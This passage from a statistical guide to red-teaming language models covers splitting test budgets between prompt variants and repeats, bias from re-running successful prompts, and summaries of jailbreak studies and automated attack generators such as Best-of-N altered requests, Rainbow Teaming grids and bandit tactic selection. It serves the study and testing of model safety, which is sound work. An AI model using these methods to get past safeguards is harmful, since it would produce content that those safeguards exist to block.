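The testers can estimate both parts from their own data, provided they run each variant at least twice. If p̂ᵢ is the share of variant i's runs that failed, Zhou and colleagues' estimates are

within = average of [M/(M − 1)] p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

between = (variance of the p̂ᵢ) − within/M

The second line subtracts within/M because the observed rates would differ by chance even if the true rates were all the same. With one run per variant, every p̂ᵢ is 0 or 1, and there is no way to tell whether a failure came from the wording or from random sampling. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in models' answers into parts due to question difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. Its simpler two-part version gives only an upper bound on the effect of wording.

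The refund test has 81 variants, each run ten times, with 12 failures in total. These failures might be spread over 12 variants or concentrated in two. The average failure rate is 1.5% either way, but the standard errors differ. The table gives them in percentage points.

| | One failure in each of 12 variants | Six failures in each of two variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling all 810 runs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
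| For these 81 variants only | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| For the wider population of wordings | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the estimate of "between" is slightly below zero, which the testers treat as zero. They have no evidence that the variants differ, and pooling does no harm. In the second case, the pooled figure is too small for the wider population and too large for the 81 variants. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their data, with pooled intervals about half the right width for predicting results on new problems and about twice the right width for the 99 problems in the test. The figure of 1.0 is rough because it rests on two weak variants.

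The row to use depends on the claim. If the shop only wants to know how the assistant handles these 81 messages, the variants are fixed and the between term drops out. A claim about customers' messages in general requires the last row, and the 81 variants must resemble a random sample of those messages, which a grid of tones and formats may not do. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The variants must also all test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring constant. It also distinguishes the effects of wording and repeats, which shrink as the test grows, from the effects of choices such as the temperature and the scoring method, which do not. A test at one temperature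 doesn't measure the failure rate at others, however large the test is, so the testers have to repeat it at other settings and report the results side by side.

### Dividing 1,000 runs

If the testers have a budget of 1,000 runs, they have to decide between many variants and many repeats. For one request, the chance of at least one failure with N randomly chosen variants and M runs of each is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − [average of (1 − p)ᴹ over all variants]ᴺ

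The expression in brackets is the chance that a randomly chosen variant passes all M of its runs, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N variants do. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) uses this formula and then averages the result over requests.

Suppose 2% of variants fail half the time and the rest never fail. A single run of a randomly chosen variant fails with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. If the testers run 1,000 variants once each, the chance of finding a failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. If they run ten variants 100 times each, they can find a failure only if at least one of the ten is a variant that sometimes fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. A hundred repeats make it practically certain that they will notice such a variant, but five would already give them a 97% chance.

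| Variants × runs | Chance of finding a failure | Standard error of the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 99.996% | 0.3 points |
| 500 × 2 | 99.95% | 0.4 points |
| 200 × 5 | 98% | 0.5 points |
| 100 × 10 | 87% | 0.7 points |
| 50 × 20 | 64% | 1.0 points |
| 10 × 100 | 18% | 2.2 points |

The last column comes from the variance formula, with between = 0.0049 and within = 0.0050. All six designs give the correct rate of 1% on average. But the testers with ten variants will usually report 0%, or about 5% if their sample includes one weak variant.

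If instead every variant fails 1% of the time, all six designs are equivalent. The average of (1 − p)ᴹ is 0.99ᴹ, and raising it to the power N gives 0.99ᴺᴹ, which is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ in every row. The between term is zero, so the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for all six designs.

For the same total number of runs, testing new variants is more likely to find a failure than repeating the same ones, unless all variants have the same failure rate, in which case the two approaches are equally likely to find one.

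This assumes that a new variant costs no more than another run. Someone may have to write it and check that it still makes the same request. For estimating the average failure rate on a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per variant as

M* = √[(within / between) × (cost of a new variant / cost of a run)]

In the example, the variances within and between variants are nearly equal, so if a new variant uses as much of the budget as 25 runs, the best number of runs per variant, M, is about 5. If it uses no more than one run does, the best M is 1.

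Repeats are also the only way to learn the failure rates of individual variants. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had a model write 384 attack prompts and ran each 50 times, for a total of 19,200 runs. They chose 384 so that the attack success rate across all attempts would have a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. One run of each prompt would have been enough for that. The 50 repeats gave them a separate rate for every prompt, which they needed to compare prompts that did well with similar ones that did badly.

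In Biroli's formula, the average over requests has to be taken last, after calculating each request's chance of failing at least once. If half the requests never fail and the other half fail in 2% of runs, the average rate is 1%. Putting 1% into the formula for 100 runs predicts that 63% of requests will fail at least once, but the true figure is 43%, since half of them can't fail at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect for success at writing correct programs. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Codex solved 70.2% because it had almost no chance of solving some problems.

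### Screening widely, then re-running the hits

The testers can get most of both benefits by splitting the test into two stages. They first run many variants once each, and then re-run only those that failed. For example, they could use 800 runs to try 800 variants and keep 200 runs for the second stage.

If 2% of variants fail half the time, the first stage will include about 16 of these weak variants, and about eight of them will fail. The testers can then re-run each of the eight 25 times, and roughly half of those re-runs will fail. If every variant instead fails 1% of the time, the first stage will also produce about eight failures, but only about two of the 200 re-runs will fail. The testers therefore need the second stage to tell the two situations apart. The shop should look for what the weak messages have in common in the first situation, but not in the second, where the failures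 don't depend on the wording.

The testers must leave the discovery run out of each variant's rate. They selected the variant because that run failed, so including it inflates the estimate. Suppose a variant has a true failure rate of 1%. On average, 0.25 of its 25 re-runs will fail, which gives the correct 1%. Including the discovery run gives 1.25 failures in 26 runs, or 4.8%. With only four re-runs, the same mistake gives 21%. Monteuuis and colleagues criticise jailbreak research for a similar mistake, because many attack methods add a prompt to their collection after a single success and so include prompts that succeeded by chance.

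Geneticists call this problem the *winner's curse*. They scan up to a million or more genetic variants for links to a disease, then retest the most promising ones in new people, and the links usually turn out weaker than they first appeared. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* distinguishes selection bias, caused by keeping only results that pass a threshold, from ranking bias, caused by picking the highest results. Red-teamers can encounter ranking bias even after a careful second stage. If eight variants all fail half the time and each gets 25 re-runs, the one with the most failures will appear to fail about 64% of the time. A tester needs a third batch of runs on that variant to report its failure rate.

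Leaving out the first stage wastes data if each variant had several runs there. *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability* notes that keeping the stages strictly separate makes real effects harder to detect, but that merging them carries over the bias from discovery. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* develops a way to combine a genetic scan with its follow-up that accounts for the selection. If each variant had only one first-stage run, that run has no information to recover and can simply be dropped.

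The first stage alone gives the average failure rate over all variants, which is 8 in 800 in the example. The re-run failure rate of about 50% applies only to variants that failed the first stage. A variant that passed may still be weak, since about eight of the 16 weak variants passed. How often failures recur in real models has to be measured by experiments with repeated runs.

### Reusing a stored sample

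Attack success rates often refer to a number of tries, such as the share of requests that fail at least once in ten variants. A tester who has already run more variants than that can calculate the figure from the stored results. Suppose S variants of one request have each had one run, and k of those runs failed. If someone picks N of the S stored runs at random, without picking any twice, the chance that at least one is a failure is

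1 − C(S − k, N) / C(S, N)

C(S, N) is the number of ways to choose N runs from S, and C(S − k, N) is the number of those choices that include no failures. If N is larger than S − k, every choice includes a failure and the result is 1. The formula also applies to S repeats of a single variant, with N as the number of repeats. Testers calculate the result for each request, then average the results to get the attack success rate over requests.

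With 2 failures in 100 stored runs, the formula gives 19% for N = 10 and 75% for N = 50. Substituting the observed rate of 2% for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gives 18% and 64%. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the stored-sample formula to score programming models, prove that it is right on average and that substituting the observed rate is not. The formula is right on average because it averages over every possible choice of N stored runs, and each choice has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ of including a failure, where p is the true failure rate.

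The smallest case shows the bias in the shortcut. Suppose p is 10% and the testers store two runs to estimate the chance of at least one failure in two tries, which is 19%. The stored-sample formula gives 100% if either run failed and 0% otherwise, so its average is 19%. The shortcut gives 75% if exactly one run failed (18% of the time), 100% if both did (1% of the time), and 0% otherwise, so its average is 14.5%.

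Being right on average doesn't make a single estimate precise. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance, which in this notation is

Σᵣ₌₁ᴺ wᵣ [(1 − p)²ᴺ⁻ʳ − (1 − p)²ᴺ]

where wᵣ is the probability that two random choices of N runs from the stored S have exactly r runs in common. The closer N is to S, the more the choices overlap and the less the averaging helps. For p = 2%, S = 100 and N = 50, the true chance is 64% and the standard error is 30 points. That is better than the 48 points from a single test of 50 runs, but still poor for one request. Averaging over many requests reduces it.

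If none of the stored runs failed, the formula gives 0 for every N, and the standard error calculated from the observed rate is also 0. The model could still fail. After 100 clean runs, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, and at that rate 50 new runs would have a 78% chance of including a failure. The formula works only up to N = S, so estimates for larger budgets require a fitted curve.

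All of this assumes that the stored runs are separate attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of theirs were not. In one set of tests, they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the replies differed only because of server batching. The replies were genuine and nothing looked wrong when they were read, but the 100 runs were in effect copies of one attempt. The team reran the whole experiment at temperature 1.

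They recommend counting the distinct replies among the N draws for each request, taking the median over requests and dividing it by N. A value near 1 means that almost every draw produced a new reply, and in their main results after the correction it was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't prove an error. A working filter that returns a standard refusal will make all the blocked draws identical, and a refund assistant with a stock sentence for late returns would also score low. A high value doesn't prove independence either, since batching alone can change a few words in each reply, so testers should also check the temperature and seed settings.

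## Experiments that separate the effect of wording from chance

Experimenters can separate the effect of wording from chance by repeating the same prompt, so that only chance can change the result, or by running several variants several times each. They can also rerun a variant that has failed once and count how often it fails again.

### Easy questions in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines question variants with repeated runs. Its 544 questions cover tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange the picture. A variant keeps the task the same, though the correct answer may change. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.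 People who tried the original questions got 91% of them right.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model got a question right in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

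Some drop is expected because a family passes only if all 16 answers are correct. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If every run of every question had the same 3.1% chance of going wrong, only 60% of families would pass. If each question instead always passed or always failed, a family would need only four successes, and 88% would pass. The actual rate of 86% is much closer to 88%, so most of the wrong answers came from questions that a model got wrong repeatedly.

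Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall, averaged over all 18 models, to questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half to questions with mixed results. Their scoring gives chance more weight than a count of wrong answers would, because a question with five correct answers out of six scores only one third. One wrong answer therefore lowers the score two thirds as much as six do.

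The published scores also give a more direct measure of how often errors recur. The chance that a model answers a question wrong in the next three runs, after one wrong answer, is the chance that all four runs are wrong divided by the chance that one run is wrong. This is 2.1% / 2.2%, or about 95%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and between 52% and 71% for the other 17 models. If all questions were equally hard for a model, three more wrong answers would follow the first only 3% of the time for the weakest model, and less often for the rest.

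The share of variation due to chance depends on the settings. The table shows the results of four runs of a question when the model reasons a lot before it answers and when it reasons little.

| Model and reasoning effort | All four right | Mixed | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 90.7% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
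| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 84.4% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest | 89.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 71.4% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

More reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's inconsistency but did not reduce its persistent errors. Repeating questions therefore tells a tester very little about this model at the highest reasoning setting, but is informative at the low setting. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, more reasoning reduced both inconsistency and persistent errors.

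A model that makes a persistent error because it lacks the skill should fail all four questions in the family, but this was uncommon. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5% is only slightly above the 77.4% it would get if its results on the four questions were unrelated. Passing one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the others.

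"Wording" has a broad meaning here, because a variant may come with a different picture, and some variants are probably just harder. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 runs, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Models from different companies failed it, so the difficulty seems to come from the question rather than a quirk of one model.

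The error rates are also higher than they would be for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions were not chosen for those models' mistakes. The scores also count refusals as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

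### Altered requests against plain repeats

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) directly compared changing a prompt's wording with repeating the same prompt, on models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and made small random surface changes that left each request readable. For each request, they sent altered versions once each until one got a harmful reply or they reached 10,000 versions. A model judged the replies, and the researchers read the ones it flagged.

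When each request was tried in up to 10,000 versions, 89% of the requests succeeded at least once against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once, unchanged, 0.6% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of successful requests grew with the number of versions, roughly following a power law. The 2025 conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method also got past reasoning models such as o1.

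Those figures mix the effect of wording with the effect of trying thousands of times. As a control, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times each at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 500 tries.

| Model | 500 altered versions | 500 plain repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | about 3% |
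| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |

The last column is each success rate divided by the improvement the preprint reports (3.5-fold, 22-fold and 3.5-fold). The preprint's text reports 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o, but its cost table lists 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% for GPT-4o at 500 versions. The two names are probably swapped in the text, so the table above follows the cost table on which model had the higher rate.

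Hughes and colleagues also tested both repeated requests and altered versions at temperature 0. Repeating an unaltered request 500 times was barely more successful than asking once, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered versions still worked, though their success rate after 10,000 versions was lower than at temperature 1. Among the text models, the drop was smallest for Claude 3 Opus (0.7%) and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro (27.7%). Changing the wording was therefore enough to find many of these failures, even with almost no randomness in sampling.

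The comparison doesn't show why altered versions do better. Hughes and colleagues credit the variety they add, but altered text might also be harder for a model to recognise as harmful, whatever the particular changes. If so, repeating one altered version 500 times could work nearly as well as sending 500 different ones. A third arm testing this would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Re-running the prompts that succeeded

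Hughes and colleagues also took the altered prompts that had succeeded once and ran each 100 more times. If those successes came from wording alone, the prompts should have kept working. The table gives the average share of re-runs that produced a harmful reply.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
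| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The preprint's overall averages are inconsistent. They are about 20% in the introduction, 30% at temperature 1 in the results section, and 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0 in the table caption. The rates for the six models in the table average 28.6% at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0, or 30% and 34% if each model is weighted by the number of requests that succeeded against it. The 30% in the results section is therefore probably right, and the 47% is probably a mistake. The rates for individual models are safer to use than any of the averages.

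The average success rates at the two temperatures are similar, but individual prompts behaved differently. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. GPT-4o's 27.6% average therefore means that roughly a quarter of the prompts were reliable, and any successes among the rest were mostly luck. At temperature 1, more prompts had success rates in between.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how much of the variation came from wording. A random search finds a version with failure rate p in proportion to p, so a version that fails twice as often is twice as likely to turn up. The expected re-run rate is therefore the average of p² divided by the average of p, over all altered versions of the request. If m is the average failure rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation (the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between versions),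 this works out as

re-run rate = m + ρ(1 − m)

When m is small, the re-run rate is close to ρ. Wording therefore accounted for at most about 15% of the variance on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 1, and chance accounted for the rest. The true shares for wording are somewhat lower, because m was not small for the requests that succeeded within a few dozen versions.

Wording can matter even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose one prompt version in 100 fails in 20% of its runs and the others never fail. The average failure rate is then 0.2%, and the weak version fails 100 times as often. Wording still accounts for only about 20% of the variance, because even the weak version usually passes.

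Hughes and colleagues looked for features shared by the successful prompts and found no clear pattern. The effect of the request itself was more predictable. They ranked the requests by how many versions each needed before one succeeded, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Testers should therefore compare wordings on the same requests.

### Success rates of individual attacks

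The re-run test covers only prompts that had already worked, whereas Freenor and colleagues ran all 384 of their attacks 50 times each. GPT-4o, at temperature 1, wrote the attacks, served as the target application and judged the results.

Many of the 384 attacks had success rates near zero, and another group spread out well above that, so an average over all of them would describe few of them. If the attacks had all been equally effective, their measured rates would have formed a single cluster around the average. For example, with a true rate of 20%, chance alone would give 50-run results a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

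Freenor and colleagues then paired each attack with the one closest to it in meaning and picked out the pairs whose success rates differed by more than a threshold. Some near-identical attacks had very different rates. The threshold has to be large because, even if two attacks both have a true success rate of 30%, their measured rates will differ by more than 18 points in about one comparison in 20 by chance.

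To check that the differences carried real information, they gave the pairs based on 50 runs to a model and asked it to improve the attack generator's instructions. They then did the same with pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single run. Both sets of pairs led to a higher average success rate, but the increase was larger with the 50-run pairs. This would be expected if wording has a real effect that single runs often obscure.

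The result comes from one model in three roles, so it may not hold for other targets. Freenor and colleagues also chose the best of ten revised generators each time by the same measure they reported, which probably inflates both improvements but doesn't obviously favour either.

### Repeating a prompt without changing it

Broadwater kept each prompt's wording fixed, so that only chance could change its result from one run to the next. The test covered four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, Broadwater ran a conventional test with three runs per prompt at temperature 0.

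In the conventional test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. Across 100 runs of each prompt at the same temperature, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies failed and 19.5% of Gemma's did. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests miss large differences between models.

The extra runs can't explain this gap by themselves, because the average of three runs and the average of 100 have the same expected value when the prompts and temperature are the same. The benchmark scores a safe reply 1, a reply that neither clearly refuses nor gives harmful help 0.5, and harmful or incoherent text 0. The replies from the 100 runs score 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma on this scale, well below the scores from three runs. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way the judge applied the criteria.

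For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 runs than after three, so some prompts that had looked safe after three runs failed occasionally. But the overall failure rates don't separate prompts that always fail from prompts that fail occasionally, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to chance.

The definition of failure changed the comparison between the models more than the temperature did:

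| What counts as a failure (temperature 0) | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also replies without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent replies | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the overall failure rates of three models and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from about 8% to about 3%. More randomness can make a model's replies to a prompt less consistent without raising its average failure rate.

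Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, also kept each prompt fixed, but counted the requests that drew at least one harmful reply. They tested four open models, two from the Llama 2 family and two from Qwen, on 100 requests from each of four public sets. With plain repeats at temperature 1, an average of 45% of requests drew a harmful reply at least once in 16 runs, 70% in 64 runs and 96.5% in 1,024 runs.

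If the judge was accurate, chance alone was therefore enough to produce a failure on nearly every request to these models. But a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 would mark 64% of requests as failures after 1,024 runs, even if every reply were safe.

Most of the 1,024 replies to a typical request are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues reduced this waste by generating 1,024 short openings, keeping those that were plausible and differed most in meaning, extending them, and selecting again until 16 or 64 full replies remained. At least one reply was a failure for 83% of requests with 16 replies and 96% with 64. Producing the 64 replies took 8% to 29% of the time needed for 1,024 full ones. Because the method deliberately keeps unusual replies, it can't estimate how often users would see these failures.

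Hajra and colleagues also compared repetition with five methods that search for better attack prompts, using one Qwen model and one set of requests. The searches succeeded on 15% to 48% of requests, while repeating the original requests 16 times succeeded on 49%. They conclude that searching for prompts can't replace sampling more replies. However, three of the five methods got only one reply to each finished prompt, while plain repetition got 16 attempts. Those three methods' success rates also rose when the researchers sampled more replies to their prompts. The searches took much more computing time, though, so repetition was still the more efficient way to find failures on this model.

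### Where the results agree

Hughes and colleagues found that new wordings did far better than repeats, while Hajra and colleagues found that repeats did better than searching for new wordings. Much of the difference probably comes from how often the original request fails. If it fails in 5% of runs, 64 repeats have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, so no new wording is needed. If it fails in 0.01% of runs, even 500 repeats have only a 5% chance.

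Hajra and colleagues' results for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, fit this explanation. With the original wording, 64 repeats jailbroke the model on 15% of requests, and 1,024 repeats did so on 56%. After they added one short fixed phrase to every request, 64 repeats jailbroke it on 99%, while the single most likely reply did so on only 64%. Adding the phrase raised the success rate more than running 16 times as many repeats did, but repeats were needed to show how vulnerable the model was to the new wording.

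In these experiments, a variant that had failed once was also much more likely to fail again than a random variant was to fail, though how much more likely varied widely. In Kelly and colleagues' test, one wrong answer was followed by three more in a row at least half the time. Similarly, about 90% of failed tests on Wan and Wang's damaged images and questions failed again. The jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found worked in only 15% to 46% of re-runs at temperature 1. One likely reason for the difference is that the models misread an easy question in much the same way each time, whereas the altered requests often left them close to the border between refusing and complying.

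A developer trying to reproduce a reported jailbreak can miss it by chance. If the jailbreak works 15% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it fails in all five of five re-runs, and the developer would need 19 re-runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A few re-runs in which the jailbreak fails after a fix are therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

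## Programs that generate variants by mixing tactics

Testers can write a few dozen prompt variants by hand. For larger tests, they use a program that combines requests and tactics from lists, usually with a language model to write the finished prompts. These programs differ mainly in how they choose the next combination. Some work through the whole list, while others use the target model's earlier replies to decide what to try.

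### Trying every combination

In full crossing, the program applies every tactic to every request. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 sets of tactics from a public collection of jailbreaks and applied each set to 125 harmful requests, which gave 114,000 prompts. Each set contained several tactics, so the prompts didn't cover every mixture of individual tactics.

Full crossing makes comparisons fair because it applies every set of tactics to the same 125 requests, so no set can look strong just because it got easier ones. But running each prompt ten times would take 1.14 million runs for one target model. Hossain and colleagues scored the text of the prompts instead. A prompt scored well if it stayed fairly close in meaning to the original request but a classifier rated it only moderately harmful. They kept 24,220 prompts, about a fifth of the total. They did this before running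 the prompts on any target model, so the scores don't show which tactics make a model fail.

Full crossing is infeasible with longer lists. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of about 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. One tactic per request gives 672 million combinations, and two give more than 8 trillion. A pairwise covering array would still need at least 672 million rows, because every request must appear with every tactic. WildTeaming, the program that came with the collection, draws combinations at random. The programs below try to improve on random selection by using the results of earlier runs.

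### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) organised the search as a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination, and the program tries to improve one cell at a time.

The refund shop could use a small grid with two kinds of unwanted promise and three tactics. Each number below is a classifier's estimated probability that the assistant's reply to the stored prompt is a failure.

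| Unwanted promise | Role-play | Emotional appeal | Change of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Free replacement | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

One update goes like this:

1. The program picks a cell to improve, favouring cells with low scores. If it weights each cell by one minus its score, it picks the 0.10 cell 24% of the time, compared with 17% in an even draw. Suppose it picks that cell.
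2. It picks a parent prompt at random from the grid, for example the role-play prompt that asks for a refund.
3. A language model rewrites the parent twice. It first changes the refund to a free replacement, then changes the role-play to an emotional appeal.
4. The program discards the new prompt if it shares too many words and phrases with its parent.
5. Otherwise the assistant answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. The judge votes several times and sees the replies in both orders, because model judges can favour a reply for its position.
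6. If the new reply is the worse failure, the new prompt replaces the old one. The other five cells stay as they are.

The repeated votes reduce the judge's errors, but the assistant answers each prompt only once. A prompt can therefore win its cell because of one unlucky answer and might not work again, as often happened with the altered requests in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues.

After 2,000 updates, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from two other small models. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried writing each new prompt from scratch and rewriting prompts only within their own cell. Both methods did worse, so a prompt that works for one combination seems to be a useful starting point for others.

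The Rainbow Teaming paper also compared its method with PAIR, a program in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. Both programs used the same model to write prompts for 100 harmful requests, and a prompt counted as successful if any of four replies was harmful. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR on 11 with 2,000. When a different judge scored the replies, Rainbow Teaming still did better, but its successes fell from 41 to 7 and PAIR's from 11 to 1.

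Samvelyan and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU, which compares the words and phrases in each prompt with those in the others. A high value means the prompts repeat one another. The final grid scored 0.42. When they removed the check in step 4, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose to 0.79 because the program reused a few effective prompts across many cells. A program that maximises only its success rate can therefore find the same failure many times.

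*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed what each cell stores and how the judge scores it. In the same update, its program would write up to 20 new prompts for the chosen cell, drop any that are too similar, and have the judge score each reply separately. Every prompt that scores above 0.6 joins the cell and stays there. If three new prompts score 0.75, 0.62 and 0.45, the first two join but the third doesn't, although Rainbow Teaming would probably have accepted it as an improvement on 0.10. Scoring replies separately also saves work, since comparing 20 new replies with 50 stored ones would take 1,000 comparisons.

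Dang and colleagues tested both programs on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with six sets of starting requests and 1,000 iterations each. When they kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, 66% to 97% of RainbowPlus's prompts succeeded, compared with 3% to 64% of Rainbow Teaming's. RainbowPlus may have made more tries, though, because it can test many prompts in an iteration where the original Rainbow Teaming tests one. RainbowPlus was faster on two models (4.8 hours instead of 8.8 on one) and slower on the other two (8.4 hours instead of 1.2 on Gemma).

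RainbowPlus also collected 6,370 to 10,418 prompts per model, against 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and their diversity scores were similar. But comparing thousands of prompts with one another takes too long, so Dang and colleagues calculated the score from one prompt per cell, which doesn't measure how much the full set of prompts varies.

Rainbow Teaming's success rate varies a lot between studies. Samvelyan and colleagues reported about 92% on Llama 3 8B, while Dang and colleagues got 36% to 47% on Llama 3.1 8B. The later test used a slightly different target, half as many iterations, and a 3-billion-parameter model to write the prompts instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. A success rate for one of these programs therefore applies to the whole set-up, including the model that writes the prompts.

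The usual diversity score, which Dang and colleagues use, compares single words, so it counts two prompts as diverse even when they use the same tactic in different words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds personas to the risk categories and attack styles. It keeps this score as its main measure, but also uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to show how much each rewritten prompt differs from the one it started from.

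### Learning which combinations to try

A grid works only if the lists are short. For the collection with 13,311 tactics, Zymet and colleagues use a *bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It has to balance reusing options that have done well against testing options it has rarely tried.

In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic and turns each text into an embedding of ten numbers. A small neural network with 2,201 weights takes these numbers and predicts how likely the combination is to succeed. The program also calculates how uncertain each prediction is, and draws a score for combination x at random:

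score(x) ~ Normal(μ(x), σ²(x)), with σ²(x) = λ g(x)ᵀ U⁻¹ g(x)

Here μ(x) is the prediction and g(x) measures how sensitive the prediction is to each of the network's weights. U is a running total built from the combinations already tried, so the uncertainty shrinks for combinations that resemble them. The program picks the combination with the highest score, an attacker model writes the prompt, the target replies and the judge decides whether the reply is a failure. The program then updates the network's weights. It can't reuse combinations that have succeeded, so it has to apply what it has learned to new ones.

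Suppose combination A has a prediction of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20. B gets the higher score 23% of the time, so the program sometimes tries it. If B's standard deviation falls to 0.05 after more trials and its prediction stays the same, B gets the higher score less than 2% of the time. The setting λ scales all the uncertainties, so a higher λ makes the program explore more.

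The table gives the results of 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B.

| | Random choice | High λ | Low λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests among the failures | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Distinct tactics among the failures | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of the requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

With low λ, the program found five times as many failures as random choice but only 22% more requests that the model would answer. It found some weak topics and kept returning to them with new tactics. With high λ, it found far fewer failures than with low λ, but 53% more of these requests than random choice. The high setting is better for a developer who wants to know which requests get through, even though 15.5% of its attempts succeed, compared with 45% at the low setting.

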